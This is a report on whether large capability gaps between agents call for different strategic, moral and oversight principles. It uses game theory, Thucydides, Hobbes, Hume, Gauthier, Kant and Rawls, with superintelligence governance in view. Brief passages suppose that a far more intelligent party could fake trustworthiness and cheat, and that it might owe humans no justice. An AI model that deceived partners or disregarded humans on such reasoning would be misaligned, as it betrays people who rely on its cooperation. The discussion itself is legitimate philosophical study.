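# Whether large capability gaps between agents require different governing principles

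## What a capability gap is and what is meant by a governing principle

A capability gap is a difference between two agents in how well they can predict, plan and achieve their goals. An agent may be a person, an animal, an organisation or a machine. The rules people follow when they keep promises, respect property, bargain and check one another's work developed among parties of roughly similar intelligence. Moral philosophers have long asked whether such rules still hold when one party is far more intelligent than the other, and game theorists, computer scientists and AI researchers have since posed their own versions of the question.

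This report addresses three questions. Does a large capability gap call for different governing principles, or do the same ones hold however large the gap is? If both parties held to the same principles, would that narrow the capability gap, or at least the difference in how well they fare? And what do the answers imply for claims that humans can, or cannot, govern a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive domain?

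People usually picture a large capability gap using examples from ordinary life. In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) asked which games a superintelligence might choose to play with people, and reasoned from how an adult plays with a child, an expert with a novice, and a human with an animal. Such analogies alone do little to settle whether a large gap requires different governing principles, because the answer depends on which analogy one starts from. An expert at Go gives a novice a handicap, usually extra stones at the start, and the two then play by the ordinary rules. An adult who plays Candy Land with a child is mostly teaching. A person who goes fishing shares no rules with the fish, and Isaksen and colleagues count fishing among their "domination games".

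### Intelligence, power, information and speed

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses "more intelligent" to mean better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering and the like. He deliberately leaves out broader notions such as success at achieving objectives. A capability gap includes that success, because the weaker party has reason to care how well the stronger one uses its means to achieve its ends. The means themselves, such as physical power, information and speed, are separate. They often accompany intelligence, but an agent can have more of any of them without being more intelligent, and vice versa.

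Some writers argue that humans have power over the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, not because they are stronger. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from airtight, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of the apparent power of human intelligence may come from accumulated culture and technology.

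Information can decide a contest even when no one's intelligence changes. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) defines a superhuman program as one that outperforms a representative human in at least one game, is outperformed by the human in none, and never plays in a way that experts judge below average. The paper assumes that the human can read the program's code and that the program cannot simulate the human's brain. In a long centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, and the pot grows each time someone continues. A human who can read the program's strategy can time the stop to come out ahead, so no program meets the definition. The proof fails if the human loses access to the code or the program can simulate the human. The theorem sets a very high bar for "superhuman", and it assumes that the human can work out the best reply from the code, which would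 take a good deal of intelligence for a large program. Still, it identifies which party can read the other as a real factor.

Speed is the easiest of the four to measure. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor's clock runs at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio that Carlsmith puts at roughly ten million. A faster agent can do more thinking before a deadline, but speed gives it no advantage when both sides have all the time they can use.

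Researchers still dispute whether capability, leaving aside power, information and speed, has a single scale. The case for one goes back to 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor of general intelligence. AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, the standard tests for such models, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise found one dominant dimension in the scores, plus a leftover one nicknamed after Anthropic's Claude models. But the *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three underlying abilities with one that found a single factor, and attributes the disagreement partly to the changing population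 of models.

A single index works even less well when it ranks humans and machines together. Most people score near-perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single index can reproduce both orderings. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) fitted four scales instead in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. At the end of August 2026, it placed the best models below human domain experts on abstract puzzles and above every human group on scientific knowledge, though it thought the lead in scientific knowledge mostly reflected breadth of recall. The data are thin, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups differently.

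Agents with uneven capabilities can be compared. Carlsmith points out that the quality of a house has many dimensions too, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. If one agent is ahead on every dimension, we can rank the two without agreeing on how to weigh the dimensions, and the definition of superintelligence describes roughly that case. Measuring the size of the lead is harder. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that existing measures can show which of two systems is better but not by how much. The best chess engines never lose to a human, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. So there is no agreed unit for the size of a gap, which matters to any claim that the governing principles change at a certain size.

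### Three senses of "principle"

"Principle" is at least as ambiguous a term as "intelligence". A strategic principle is a general law about how agents act, or would do best to act, given what others do. A moral principle is a norm said to bind the parties, such as keeping promises or respecting property. An oversight rule specifies who may check, correct or overrule whom.

Suppose an antique dealer offers to buy a stamp album from a ten-year-old. The same strategic principle applies as with an adult seller. A dealer out for profit will offer only as much as it takes to get the seller to agree, which depends on what the seller knows and could get elsewhere, so the child will probably do worse than an adult would. The gap between dealer and child probably doesn't call for a different moral principle either, since the rule against lying about the album's worth applies to both sales, although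 many people would judge the lie to the child more harshly. It does call for a different oversight rule, because the child's parents may call off the sale, and nobody has that authority over a competent adult.

The Go handicap rule, "Give the weaker player enough stones to make the game even", is the same for every pair of players, but the starting board it produces depends on the gap between them. One can rewrite almost any difference in treatment this way, as a constant principle that takes the gap as an input. Calling the principles "the same" is then true but nearly uninformative, unless one also says how much the treatment varies.

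### The basic terms of game theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. These outcomes are judged by the players' own preferences. A player is anyone who makes choices, and a payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome.

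In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in a bet. In a non-zero-sum game, both can gain, as in trade, or both can lose, as in war. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. If the child and the dealer don't agree, for example, the child keeps the album and the dealer keeps the money.

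Capability enters these definitions only through the word "rational". Encyclopedia.com's *Game Theory* states that if an outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, then some player chose a suboptimal strategy or some players misperceived the situation. A less capable player is more likely to make either error, and a more capable player is better able to take advantage of it.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest game that shows what intelligence can and cannot achieve. Two players simultaneously lay down a penny each, heads or tails up. In this version, the less intelligent player wins if the pennies match, and the opponent wins if they differ. The table gives the less intelligent player's payoff, and the opponent's payoff is the negative of that number.

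| Weaker player's penny | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | +1 |

If the weaker player shows heads with probability *p* and the opponent independently shows heads with probability *q*, the weaker player's average payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). If the weaker player decides by tossing a fair coin in private, *p* is one half and the average payoff is 0 for any *q*, however capable the opponent is.

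If the coin is taken away and the opponent can foresee each move, the opponent shows tails whenever the weaker player is about to show heads, and heads if tails is coming. The weaker player's payoff is then −1 in every round.

Game theory calls these numbers the value and the pure maxmin. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee by randomising, however able the opponent. The pure maxmin is the highest payoff a player can guarantee when the opponent foresees each of its moves. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the payoff when the player picks row *i* and the opponent column *j*, the pure maxmin is the maximum over *i* of the minimum over *j* of *a*ᵢⱼ. In matching pennies the value is 0 and the pure maxmin is −1. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, and Karlin and Peres (2015) stress in *Game Theory, Alive* that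 a player can secure it even if the opponent knows the player's strategy. In matching pennies, the weaker player can announce that it will toss a coin without lowering its average payoff, as long as the result of the toss stays secret.

The difference between the value and the pure maxmin is the most that a player who plays well can lose by being foreseen, and it varies from game to game. Karlin and Peres give one game in which a single fixed move guarantees 2 and the value is also 2, so foreseeing that move gives the opponent no advantage. In another, a Hider puts one coin in his left hand or two in his right, and a Chooser picks a hand and keeps what she finds. Her pure maxmin is 0, because whichever hand she picks may be empty. If she chooses at random, with a two-thirds chance of picking the left hand, she guarantees herself two thirds of a coin on average, however intelligent the Hider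 is. The value depends on the rules and on which role the player has.

In Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter", which Science News' *The tell-tale anecdote* quotes, a schoolboy wins at a guessing game of even and odd by working out how clever each opponent is and reasoning as that opponent would. This method would not help him against an opponent who chose by flipping a coin, because he would have no reasoning to copy.

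Most players are neither perfectly random nor fully predictable. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) analyses a player who has too few coin tosses for the number of rounds. The opponent lists every sequence of moves the tosses could produce, removes those ruled out by the play so far, and bets on the move that comes next in most of the remaining sequences. Against this opponent, a player with fewer than 75 random bits for 100 rounds loses at least a quarter of a point per round on average, and a player with none loses every round. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) gives the same kind of bound for any shortfall in unpredictability, including biased play.

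That attack takes enormous computing power, since the list of sequences doubles with each extra bit. Budinich and Fortnow show that when players have limited computing time, a player can stretch a short run of true coin tosses into a long run that looks random, while losing almost nothing by doing so. This holds provided that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. So the size of the gap can matter when a player is short of coin tosses, because that player is safe only against opponents below a certain strength. A player with enough coin tosses is safe against any opponent.

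A shared principle can equalize outcomes without narrowing a capability gap. In matching pennies, for example, two players who both choose by tossing a coin finish level on average, however far apart their capabilities are.

The guarantee holds only if the opponent does not peek at the coin, take the pennies or make the weaker player play some other game. The weaker player must also be able to find the protective strategy, which it may not be able to do in larger games. Ismail notes that in the board game Hex, a short argument proves that the first player wins with optimal play, yet nobody has solved the game analytically. A novice who moves first against an expert therefore has a winning strategy but does not know what it is. Most dealings are also not zero-sum, so a player may care less about what it can guarantee than about what it can get the other side to agree to.

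### The possible answers

The question of whether a large capability gap calls for different principles has four possible answers, and a person can give different answers for strategy, morals and oversight. People who claim that humans can or cannot govern a superintelligence often don't separate these three, which is one source of the dilemmas their claims face.

The same principles may hold at every gap. The coin-tosser's guarantee does, and so does any moral norm that binds agents simply because they can reason. A gap may still change what the principles require in a particular case, as it changes the number of handicap stones in Go.

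Change may instead be gradual. Parents give children more say over their own money at twelve than at six, but the increase doesn't happen on any single birthday. This view requires ordering gaps from smaller to larger, which existing measures more or less allow.

Another possibility is that a gap makes no difference below some threshold and different rules apply above it. An age of majority works like this, and some theorems about repeated games put a threshold where one player's complexity is exponentially greater than the other's. Of the four answers, the lack of an agreed scale is the biggest problem for this one, because its defenders have to say where the threshold lies and how anyone could tell that a pair of agents had crossed it.

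The last possibility is a difference in kind, where one party has an ability that the other lacks entirely. An angler cannot bargain with a trout, for example, because a trout cannot understand an offer. The gap between a superintelligence and humans would not be quite the same, because humans can understand offers, make promises and toss coins, and would keep those abilities however intelligent the superintelligence became. But the superintelligence might have abilities with no human counterpart. Whether that would matter depends on whether the governing principles rest on abilities that both parties have or on abilities that only one has.

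## The argument that justice requires rough equality of power

An old argument holds that a large enough capability gap changes the moral principles, because justice binds only parties who can help or harm each other. "Justice" here means a narrow set of norms, chiefly keeping promises, respecting property and not taking things by force, and doesn't include kindness. Thucydides attributed a version of the argument to Athenian envoys, Thomas Hobbes and David Hume developed it into a philosophical theory, and David Gauthier rebuilt it in the 1980s using game theory. They disagree about how much inequality puts a party outside justice.

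### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and roughly 3,400 soldiers against Melos, a small island that Spartans had settled. The Melians had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land. Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue in *The Peloponnesian War*. The Athenian envoys decline to argue that Athens deserves its empire, and ask the Melians not to plead that they have done Athens no wrong, since "right, as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power". They offer to let the Melians keep their land if Melos submits and pays tribute.

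The envoys' remark can be mistaken for a moral principle, but they support it with a strategic argument. They say that gods and men, by a law of their nature, rule wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same with the same power. This is a claim about how agents act, so someone could accept it and still think the Athenians were in the wrong. The envoys never deny this and only refuse to discuss it.

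The Melians accept the restriction and argue from Athens's interests. They say that appeals to fairness are a common protection for anyone in danger, and that Athens may need this protection more than most because it will face the heaviest vengeance if its empire falls. They add that attacking one neutral will turn the others into enemies. The Athenians reply that they will take the risk. They fear a revolt by their own subjects more than defeat by Sparta, and those subjects would think Athens was afraid if it left a weak island alone. Athens has little to fear from Melos itself but is vulnerable to third parties, and the two sides disagree about what those parties would conclude from its treatment of Melos.

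The Melians refused the terms and trusted Sparta to rescue them, but Sparta did not. During the siege they twice captured part of the Athenian lines. After reinforcements arrived from Athens and some Melians turned traitor, the city surrendered. The Athenians killed all the grown men they took, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists to live there. Athens's advantage was in ships and soldiers. The Melians misjudged Sparta, but they reasoned about as well as the Athenian envoys did, and their reasoning did not change the outcome.

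### Hobbes on mutual danger

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that no individual has the kind of power over others that Athens had over Melos, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by secret plotting or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind, since practical judgement comes from experience, and people who spend equal time on the same things gain equal experience of them. He joked, as further evidence, that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, and there is no better sign of a fair distribution than that.

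In Hobbes's account, equality leads to war before it leads to justice. Two people who want the same thing both have some hope of getting it, so they become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. Without a common power to keep people in awe, nothing is unjust. But nobody in this condition, "how strong or wise soever he be", can count on living out a natural lifespan. Everyone therefore has reason to seek peace and to give up the right to do whatever they like, if others do too. Hobbes calls this mutual transfer of rights a contract. He adds that promises bind people only because they fear what will happen if they break them.

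Without rough equality of power, the argument does not reach its conclusion. Someone whom no plot or alliance could kill would have no need to give up any rights in exchange for safety, and no reason to fear breaking a promise.

Hobbes's claim that people have roughly equal minds also explicitly excludes science, the skill of reasoning from general rules, which he says very few people have and only in a few things. A far more intelligent party would presumably be furthest ahead in that skill. His argument that equal time gives people equal experience wouldn't cover such a party either, because an agent that thinks much faster gains more experience in the same hour. So when the capability gap is large, his argument for equality rests only on the claim that the weak can kill the strong, which applies even to a brilliant scientist, who is vulnerable while asleep.

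### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes circumstances in which justice would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, or if people cared about everyone else as much as about themselves, nobody would bother with property. At the other extreme, survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them, no matter who owned it, and a decent man stranded among ruffians may arm himself with anyone's sword. Hume concludes that justice binds no one in these cases because it is no longer useful. Ordinary life falls between the extremes, which is why people need rules of property.

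He then imagines a rational species living among humans but far weaker than they are. The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. The rules of justice owe their existence and their authority entirely to their usefulness.
2. Where circumstances make the rules useless, they bind nobody.
3. Between two parties, the rules are useful only if each can make the other feel the effects of its resentment.
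4. The imagined creatures are so weak "both of body and mind" that they could never do this, however badly humans provoked them.
5. So humans would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing that humans wanted to take.
6. The laws of humanity would still oblige humans to treat them gently.

The last two steps distinguish having property, which a creature can refuse to hand over, from having only a claim to gentle treatment. A creature with only that claim keeps its things by the owners' permission, and only compassion stops the owners from withdrawing that permission.

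The third step is the most doubtful, because a rule can be useful to one party and useless to another. A rule against robbing the weak creatures would be extremely useful to them. Hume can call it useless only by ignoring their interests, and he justifies this by saying that human dealings with them would not be "society", which "supposes a degree of equality". But the argument was more or less supposed to settle whether such creatures belong to the society whose good matters. A defender could answer that Hume is explaining how rules of justice come about. People adopt rules that benefit them, and the strong would never adopt this one. That may well be true, but it is a claim about motives, like the Athenians', and it doesn't show that the strong would commit no injustice by robbing the creatures.

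Hume also requires much less power for justice to apply than the Athenians did. The creatures he places outside justice are incapable of *all* resistance, even under the highest provocation. The Melians fought their way into the siege lines twice, so they would count as parties to justice by his test, though not by the envoys'.

### Animals, colonised peoples and women

Of Hume's three examples, only the relation of humans to animals fits. He says humans are plainly in this position with regard to animals, and he leaves it to others to decide how far animals have reason.

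His next example is the European treatment of Native Americans, about whom he writes with open contempt. He says Europeans' great superiority "tempted us to imagine" that they stood towards these peoples as humans stand towards animals, and that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that the Europeans were wrong. If so, the argument is dangerous in practice, because the stronger party decides whether the weaker one can resist, and benefits from deciding that the weaker one cannot. The example also undermines the sixth step, which relies on compassion to protect those whom justice does not cover. By Hume's own account, compassion failed to protect Native Americans.

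Hume's last example is women. In many nations, he writes, men have reduced women to something like slavery and left them unable to own property. Men everywhere are strong enough to keep this up as long as they stay united. Yet women commonly break up the men's "confederacy" by persuasion and charm, and gain a share in the rights of society. So physical weakness alone doesn't put anyone outside justice, because there are other ways to make one's displeasure felt and because the strong may not stay united. But where the men's alliance holds, Hume's premises imply that women have no complaint of injustice. Although he calls such a regime a "severe tyranny", by his own argument he can fault it only for a lack of humanity.

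Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that Hume had women in mind when he added rough equality as a third condition for justice in the *Enquiry*. His earlier *Treatise* had given only two conditions, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. It had also described the special duties of chastity that society placed on women, which raised the question of whether women had any part in making those rules or whether men had imposed them. Baier thinks this led him to add the third condition.

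Baier objects that Hume confuses taking part in making the rules with being protected by them. Children can have rights under laws that only adults agreed on, and the weak creatures might likewise have rights under rules that only the strong had made. On the most charitable reading, Baier says, Hume means that the creatures cannot *depend* on such protection. This reading makes his conclusion more plausible but much weaker, because it allows that the powerless may have rights and claims only that they have no means of securing them.

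A defender of Hume might reply that adults protect children because they love them, and because children grow up and can then repay good treatment or resent bad treatment. Neither reason would apply to a permanently weaker species that nobody loved.

### From the circumstances of justice to Gauthier's bargain

John Rawls took up Hume's conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called them the circumstances of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes these as the conditions under which rules of justice are both possible and necessary. They include moderate scarcity and some prospect that everyone will benefit from cooperation. Rawls also lists the condition that people have roughly similar physical and mental powers, or at least that nobody can dominate the rest.

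A weak party that could do no harm might still be included in justice if a stronger party expected to benefit from cooperating with it, as a warlord would from working with a skilled but unarmed craftsman. Hume's powerless creatures lack this route to inclusion, and they are outside justice because they cannot hurt anyone.

For Rawls, the circumstances of justice determine only whether questions of justice arise, and they don't let the strong dictate the answers. He asks what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance". *Contractualism and Animals* explains that these people know the general truths of psychology and economics but not their own qualities, including how intelligent they are. Nobody can therefore press for rules that favour the clever.

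Gauthier is a contractarian, meaning that he thinks moral norms get their force from agreement for mutual advantage. Unlike people behind a veil of ignorance, his bargainers know exactly what talents and possessions they have. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) sets out to show that self-interest, properly understood, leads such people to accept moral limits.

Gauthier starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two parties does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat than if both keep their agreement. His solution, which he calls constrained maximisation, is for people to adopt a settled disposition to keep agreements with others who share it and to withhold cooperation from everyone else. People with this disposition can trust one another and collect gains that cheats miss.

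The terms of cooperation come from a bargain. Each party compares what it gives up with the most it could have hoped for, and they settle on the outcome that makes the largest such concession as small as possible. As a formula, a party's relative concession is

(best possible payoff − actual payoff) ÷ (best possible payoff − starting payoff).

Suppose a strong farmer harvests 10 sacks of grain working alone and a weak one harvests 2, but together they could harvest 20. Cooperation adds 8 sacks, so the strong farmer could hope for at most 18 and the weak one for at most 10. Gauthier's rule gives them 14 and 6. Each concedes 4 of a possible 8 sacks, and any other split would make one of them concede more.

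The result depends heavily on where the bargaining starts. The table adds a second case, in which the strong farmer has seized the weak farmer's 2 sacks before bargaining begins.

| Situation before the bargain | Strong farmer's start | Weak farmer's start | Strong farmer's final share | Weak farmer's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each farms undisturbed | 10 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| The strong farmer seizes the weak one's harvest | 12 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

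Gauthier rules out the second case because he holds that fair procedures give an impartial outcome "only from an impartial initial position" (quoted by Lehning in *Right Constraints?*). James Buchanan had started the bargain from what people would hold after fending for themselves, and John Harsanyi from what they would get if they all carried out their threats. Gauthier rejects both starting points in favour of what he calls the proviso, a condition he traces to John Locke, under which nobody may better their own situation by worsening someone else's.

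### What the proviso leaves unprotected

The proviso protects the weak farmer's 2 sacks but does nothing about the difference between 10 sacks and 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that natural inequalities in talent could bring domination back even if nobody had ever coerced anyone. If the stronger party's ability grew a thousandfold, the proviso would let that party keep everything the ability produced.

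The proviso also protects only those whose cooperation is worth having. If the two farmers could harvest no more together than apart, the strong farmer would gain nothing by bargaining and 2 sacks by robbery. Gauthier offers the proviso as the basis for trade and cooperation, so a party that wants neither has no self-interested reason to respect it.

Even a useful partner may be at risk. Suppose the total from cooperation is again 20 sacks, of which the strong farmer gets 14, but he can now buy a machine that would bring in 15 if he drove the weak farmer off and worked both plots. He would then gain more by taking her land than by cooperating with her, although she is as productive as before. Her safety depends on being worth more to him as a partner than he could gain by getting rid of her, and that can change without any change on her part.

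Gauthier argues that self-interested people have a reason to respect the proviso because agreements have to last, and someone whom the other party robbed beforehand has little reason to keep the bargain that follows. This is a good reason for people who need each other's willing compliance. But a party that could easily force the other to comply, or watch it closely enough to catch every breach, would not need the other to be willing.

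Gauthier later revised the theory, and in 2013 he described the parties as rational cooperators who don't want to leave any joint benefit unclaimed. They choose the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. The revised theory gives a different account of why cooperation is rational, but it still divides only the gains from cooperation, so a party with whom cooperation produces no gains receives nothing under it.

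Eggers's *A challenge to contractarianism* shows that inability to give express consent cannot be what excludes animals or small children from such a contract, because modern contractarians like Gauthier are explicit that the agreement is purely hypothetical. If they are excluded, it is because nobody has a self-interested reason to make terms with them. By the same logic, being able to talk, promise and understand an offer would not be enough to include anyone.

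A difference in intelligence causes a further problem for constrained maximisation, which works only if people can tell who has the disposition to keep agreements. A much more intelligent party might fake this disposition perfectly, benefit from being trusted, and cheat when the stakes were high enough. The weaker party would probably find it harder to fake, which would make it the more trustworthy partner but also the one more likely to be cheated.

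### Disability, trust and third parties

Gauthier's contract seems to exclude the severely disabled, the global poor and animals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which names Martha Nussbaum and Eva Kittay among the philosophers who find this unacceptable. The objection is that everyone is owed certain duties whatever their powers or abilities, whereas contractarianism makes it irrational to treat truly powerless people as equals. Kittay adds that the contract will tend to undervalue the needs of those who care for the people it excludes.

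Contractarians can accept the conclusion and say that the powerless must rely on charity, which was roughly Hume's position. Most have instead tried to show that the contract covers more people than it seems to.

Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute, or could with some accommodation, so everyone gains from including them. For those who cannot, he proposes an insurance scheme that the parties would set up to their mutual advantage. The scheme needs everyone to pay the same premium, but people who know they are healthy have no self-interested reason to pay as much as those who are already disabled. It would work behind a veil of ignorance, where people don't know whether they are healthy, but Gauthier's bargainers do know. The case for insurance is weaker still when the gap is between two kinds of agent, because a party that was certain never to become weak, unlike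 a healthy person who may become disabled, would have nothing to insure against.

Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers appeal to trust instead. Agreements are easier to enforce when people trust one another, and disabled people who rely on carers contribute to this trust when they set aside the fear of neglect and trust their carers. But the argument depends on people losing the urge to cheat as they get used to cooperating. Critics doubt that this happens even in humans, and no one could take it for granted in an agent with a different psychology.

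Andrew Cohen's proposal covers animals. Bob might agree to cooperate with Jane only if she also recognises duties to his dog, Rosko. Jane would then owe something to Rosko himself, although he can neither bargain nor reciprocate. Julia Tanner objects that this protection lasts only as long as people like Bob care, and extends only to the animals they happen to like. Cohen's approach is still one of the few ways for a powerless party to gain real protection through a self-interested bargain, but it requires a patron with bargaining power.

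Strong parties can also use agreements among themselves against the weak. Carole Pateman argues that men have had such agreements, often tacit, to dominate and exploit women, and Charles Mills argues the same about white people and non-white people. A contractarian can answer that excluding women and non-white people was irrational, since they had plenty to contribute. This answer condemns the exclusion only as wasteful, and it would not apply if the excluded had nothing to offer.

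### Where intelligence comes in

Thucydides's envoys, Hobbes and Hume all make justice depend on whether one party is vulnerable to the other, and Gauthier adds whether it has anything to gain from the other. None of them makes justice depend on intelligence as such. A genius would still have good reason to deal justly with neighbours who could starve her out, and a tyrant with an impregnable fortress might have no such reason even if he were dull-witted.

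Intelligence matters in these arguments because it can remove vulnerability. Hobbes says the weak can threaten the strong through secret plots and alliances. Someone who could foresee the plots and set the allies against one another would be safe from both, even without being physically stronger. A more intelligent agent could also stop needing partners by finding substitutes for whatever they supply. How much a lead in intelligence would achieve depends on the circumstances, and many leads would achieve very little.

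Hume mentions one case in which intelligence changes the rules directly. He says the most obvious rule of property would give the most to the most virtuous people. Humans can't use this rule because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates their own, so they need cruder rules that don't require judging merit. But the rule "would certainly have place" in "a perfect theocracy", where an infinitely intelligent being decided each case individually. The case for such a governor depends on its being good as well as intelligent, and Hume doesn't discuss how its subjects would find out whether it was good.

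Humans would be in the position of Hume's creatures if they faced a party that they could never make feel their resentment. That party would owe them no justice, and they would hold their homes and savings only by its permission. The laws of humanity would require it to treat them gently, if those laws bound it at all. Hume bases this protection on compassion, which he could take for granted because the strong party in his example was human. His argument doesn't extend the protection to humans facing an agent that lacks compassion.

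His test excludes only those who are incapable of any resistance, so humans would still be owed justice if they could damage something the stronger party needed, withhold work it relied on, or side with one of its rivals. They could also make the Melians' argument that a party that may one day meet someone stronger has a reason to keep up the practice of treating the weak fairly. That argument failed at Melos, even though Athens had a powerful enemy at the time.

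Hume's premises would also apply to humans if they lost this leverage altogether. Anyone who uses them to explain why humans owe animals no justice must accept that a party humans could not retaliate against would do humans no injustice by taking what they had, though the act could still be called cruel. Calling it unjust would require basing justice on something other than the power to retaliate. The ability to reason would give humans a claim to justice but probably not most animals, while the capacity to suffer would give animals a claim too.

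## The argument that the same principles bind every rational being

A rival tradition bases moral principles on the ability to reason, so they bind any agent that can reason, however powerful. In Book III of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume described this view in order to reject it. According to Hume, rationalists held that some actions fit a situation and others don't, that these facts are the same for every rational being who considers them, and that the resulting standards bind God as well as humans. The capability gap between humans and God is the largest possible, so the claim covers every smaller gap too.

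Hume says that rationalists treat morality like truth, as something people discover by comparing ideas. On this view, morality resembles arithmetic. A brilliant mathematician may factor a number that no one else can, but its factors are the same for everyone. Likewise, a more intelligent agent could work out more of what morality requires, and could do more about it, but it would have to meet the same standards as everyone else.

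Hume objects that rationalists never explain what the "fitness" of an action is. He thinks reason can establish only four kinds of relation with certainty: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. All four also hold between lifeless objects, so if morality consisted in any of them, lifeless objects could be virtuous.

Immanuel Kant's version avoids this objection, because it concerns the rules that agents choose to act on, and stones don't choose rules. Kant held that the moral law applies to humans because they can reason, and so applies to any other being that can reason. *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life*, an article on the ethics of synthetic biology, infers that manufactured humans who could reason would have the same moral status as anyone else.

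One of Kant's tests is whether everyone could act on the same rule. Suppose a borrower promises to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the rule fails. The borrower's intelligence plays no part in the test, but a very intelligent agent might try to bring it in by adopting the rule that anyone clever enough never to get caught may make false promises. Everyone could follow that rule without destroying trust, since few would qualify and nobody would find out.

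Kant's better-known principle is that people must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. It rules out a false promise to repay a loan even if the liar never gets caught, because the liar still uses the lender for a purpose the lender had no chance to refuse. On Kant's view, Hume's imaginary creatures also have the same claim to justice as anyone else, because Hume stipulated that they were rational. Hume had denied them that claim because they were too weak to retaliate.

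### Equality above a threshold

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that moral standing can depend on the ability to reason without being greater in people who reason better. He used the idea of a range property, which everything within certain limits has equally, although the underlying feature varies. His example is being inside a circle: if the radius is 1, a point 0.1 from the centre and a point 0.9 from the centre are equally inside.

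Rawls applied this idea to "moral personality", meaning the capacities to form a conception of a good life and to have a sense of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees, but everyone who has enough of them counts equally. Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher, defines a range property more formally as a yes-or-no property that applies when something falls within a given range on a scale. In *One Another's Equals* (2017), he examines rationality, moral capacity, free will and the ability to love as range properties that could support human equality.

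Rawls's circle is a slightly misleading picture of a large capability gap, because a point can leave a circle in any direction, while Rawls sets only a minimum for counting as a moral person. An agent could not become too intelligent to count, and humans would still count if a far more intelligent agent appeared.

But Rawls still has to explain why differences above the minimum don't matter. A village ten yards inside a border and a city a hundred miles inside it are equally subject to the country's laws because the government's authority extends to the border. Richard Arneson objects that Rawls gives no comparable reason and never says where the minimum lies. Arneson also doubts that any basis for equality will work. In a passage quoted in *On The Problem of Defending Basic Equality*, he argues that a proposed basis either comes in degrees, and so supports unequal standing, or is all-or-nothing,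 and is then "too flimsy or insubstantial" to support equality.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* examines where to set the minimum level of reasoning supposed to be enough for full moral status. It is hard to see how falling just short of that level could justify treating a being so differently. Philosophers often reply that the line is merely vague, like the right voting age, which is clearly above 3 and below 30. The paper answers that a vague zone also has edges, and that a vague line is harder to accept when it decides who has rights. Physics explains why water freezes at a definite point even though temperature varies smoothly, but nothing comparable explains where moral personality begins.

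The paper concludes that crossing a threshold can change moral status only moderately, and that any large difference in status must come from distance from the threshold. So nobody can consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above animals. The paper rejects the second claim. Someone who gave up equality instead would have to let distance count above the threshold too, and a superintelligence would be far above humans.

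Shelly Kagan avoids choosing a minimum level of autonomy for having rights by giving some rights to any being with any autonomy, and stronger rights to beings with more. Under this view, humans would keep their rights, but a more autonomous agent would have stronger ones.

### Whether anything could rank above a person

Humans drew the line for full moral status just below themselves, which is reason to ask whether it should be higher. Allen Buchanan argues that it should not. Agar (2012) sets out Buchanan's argument in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* in order to criticise it. According to Buchanan, persons have their status because they have the capacity for practical reasoning, or for holding others to account and answering to them. Any being with this capacity has the same status, however well it uses the capacity. People already differ a great deal in how well they reason,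 and we don't rank their moral status accordingly. So increasing the capacity would produce an enhanced person and not a being of higher status.

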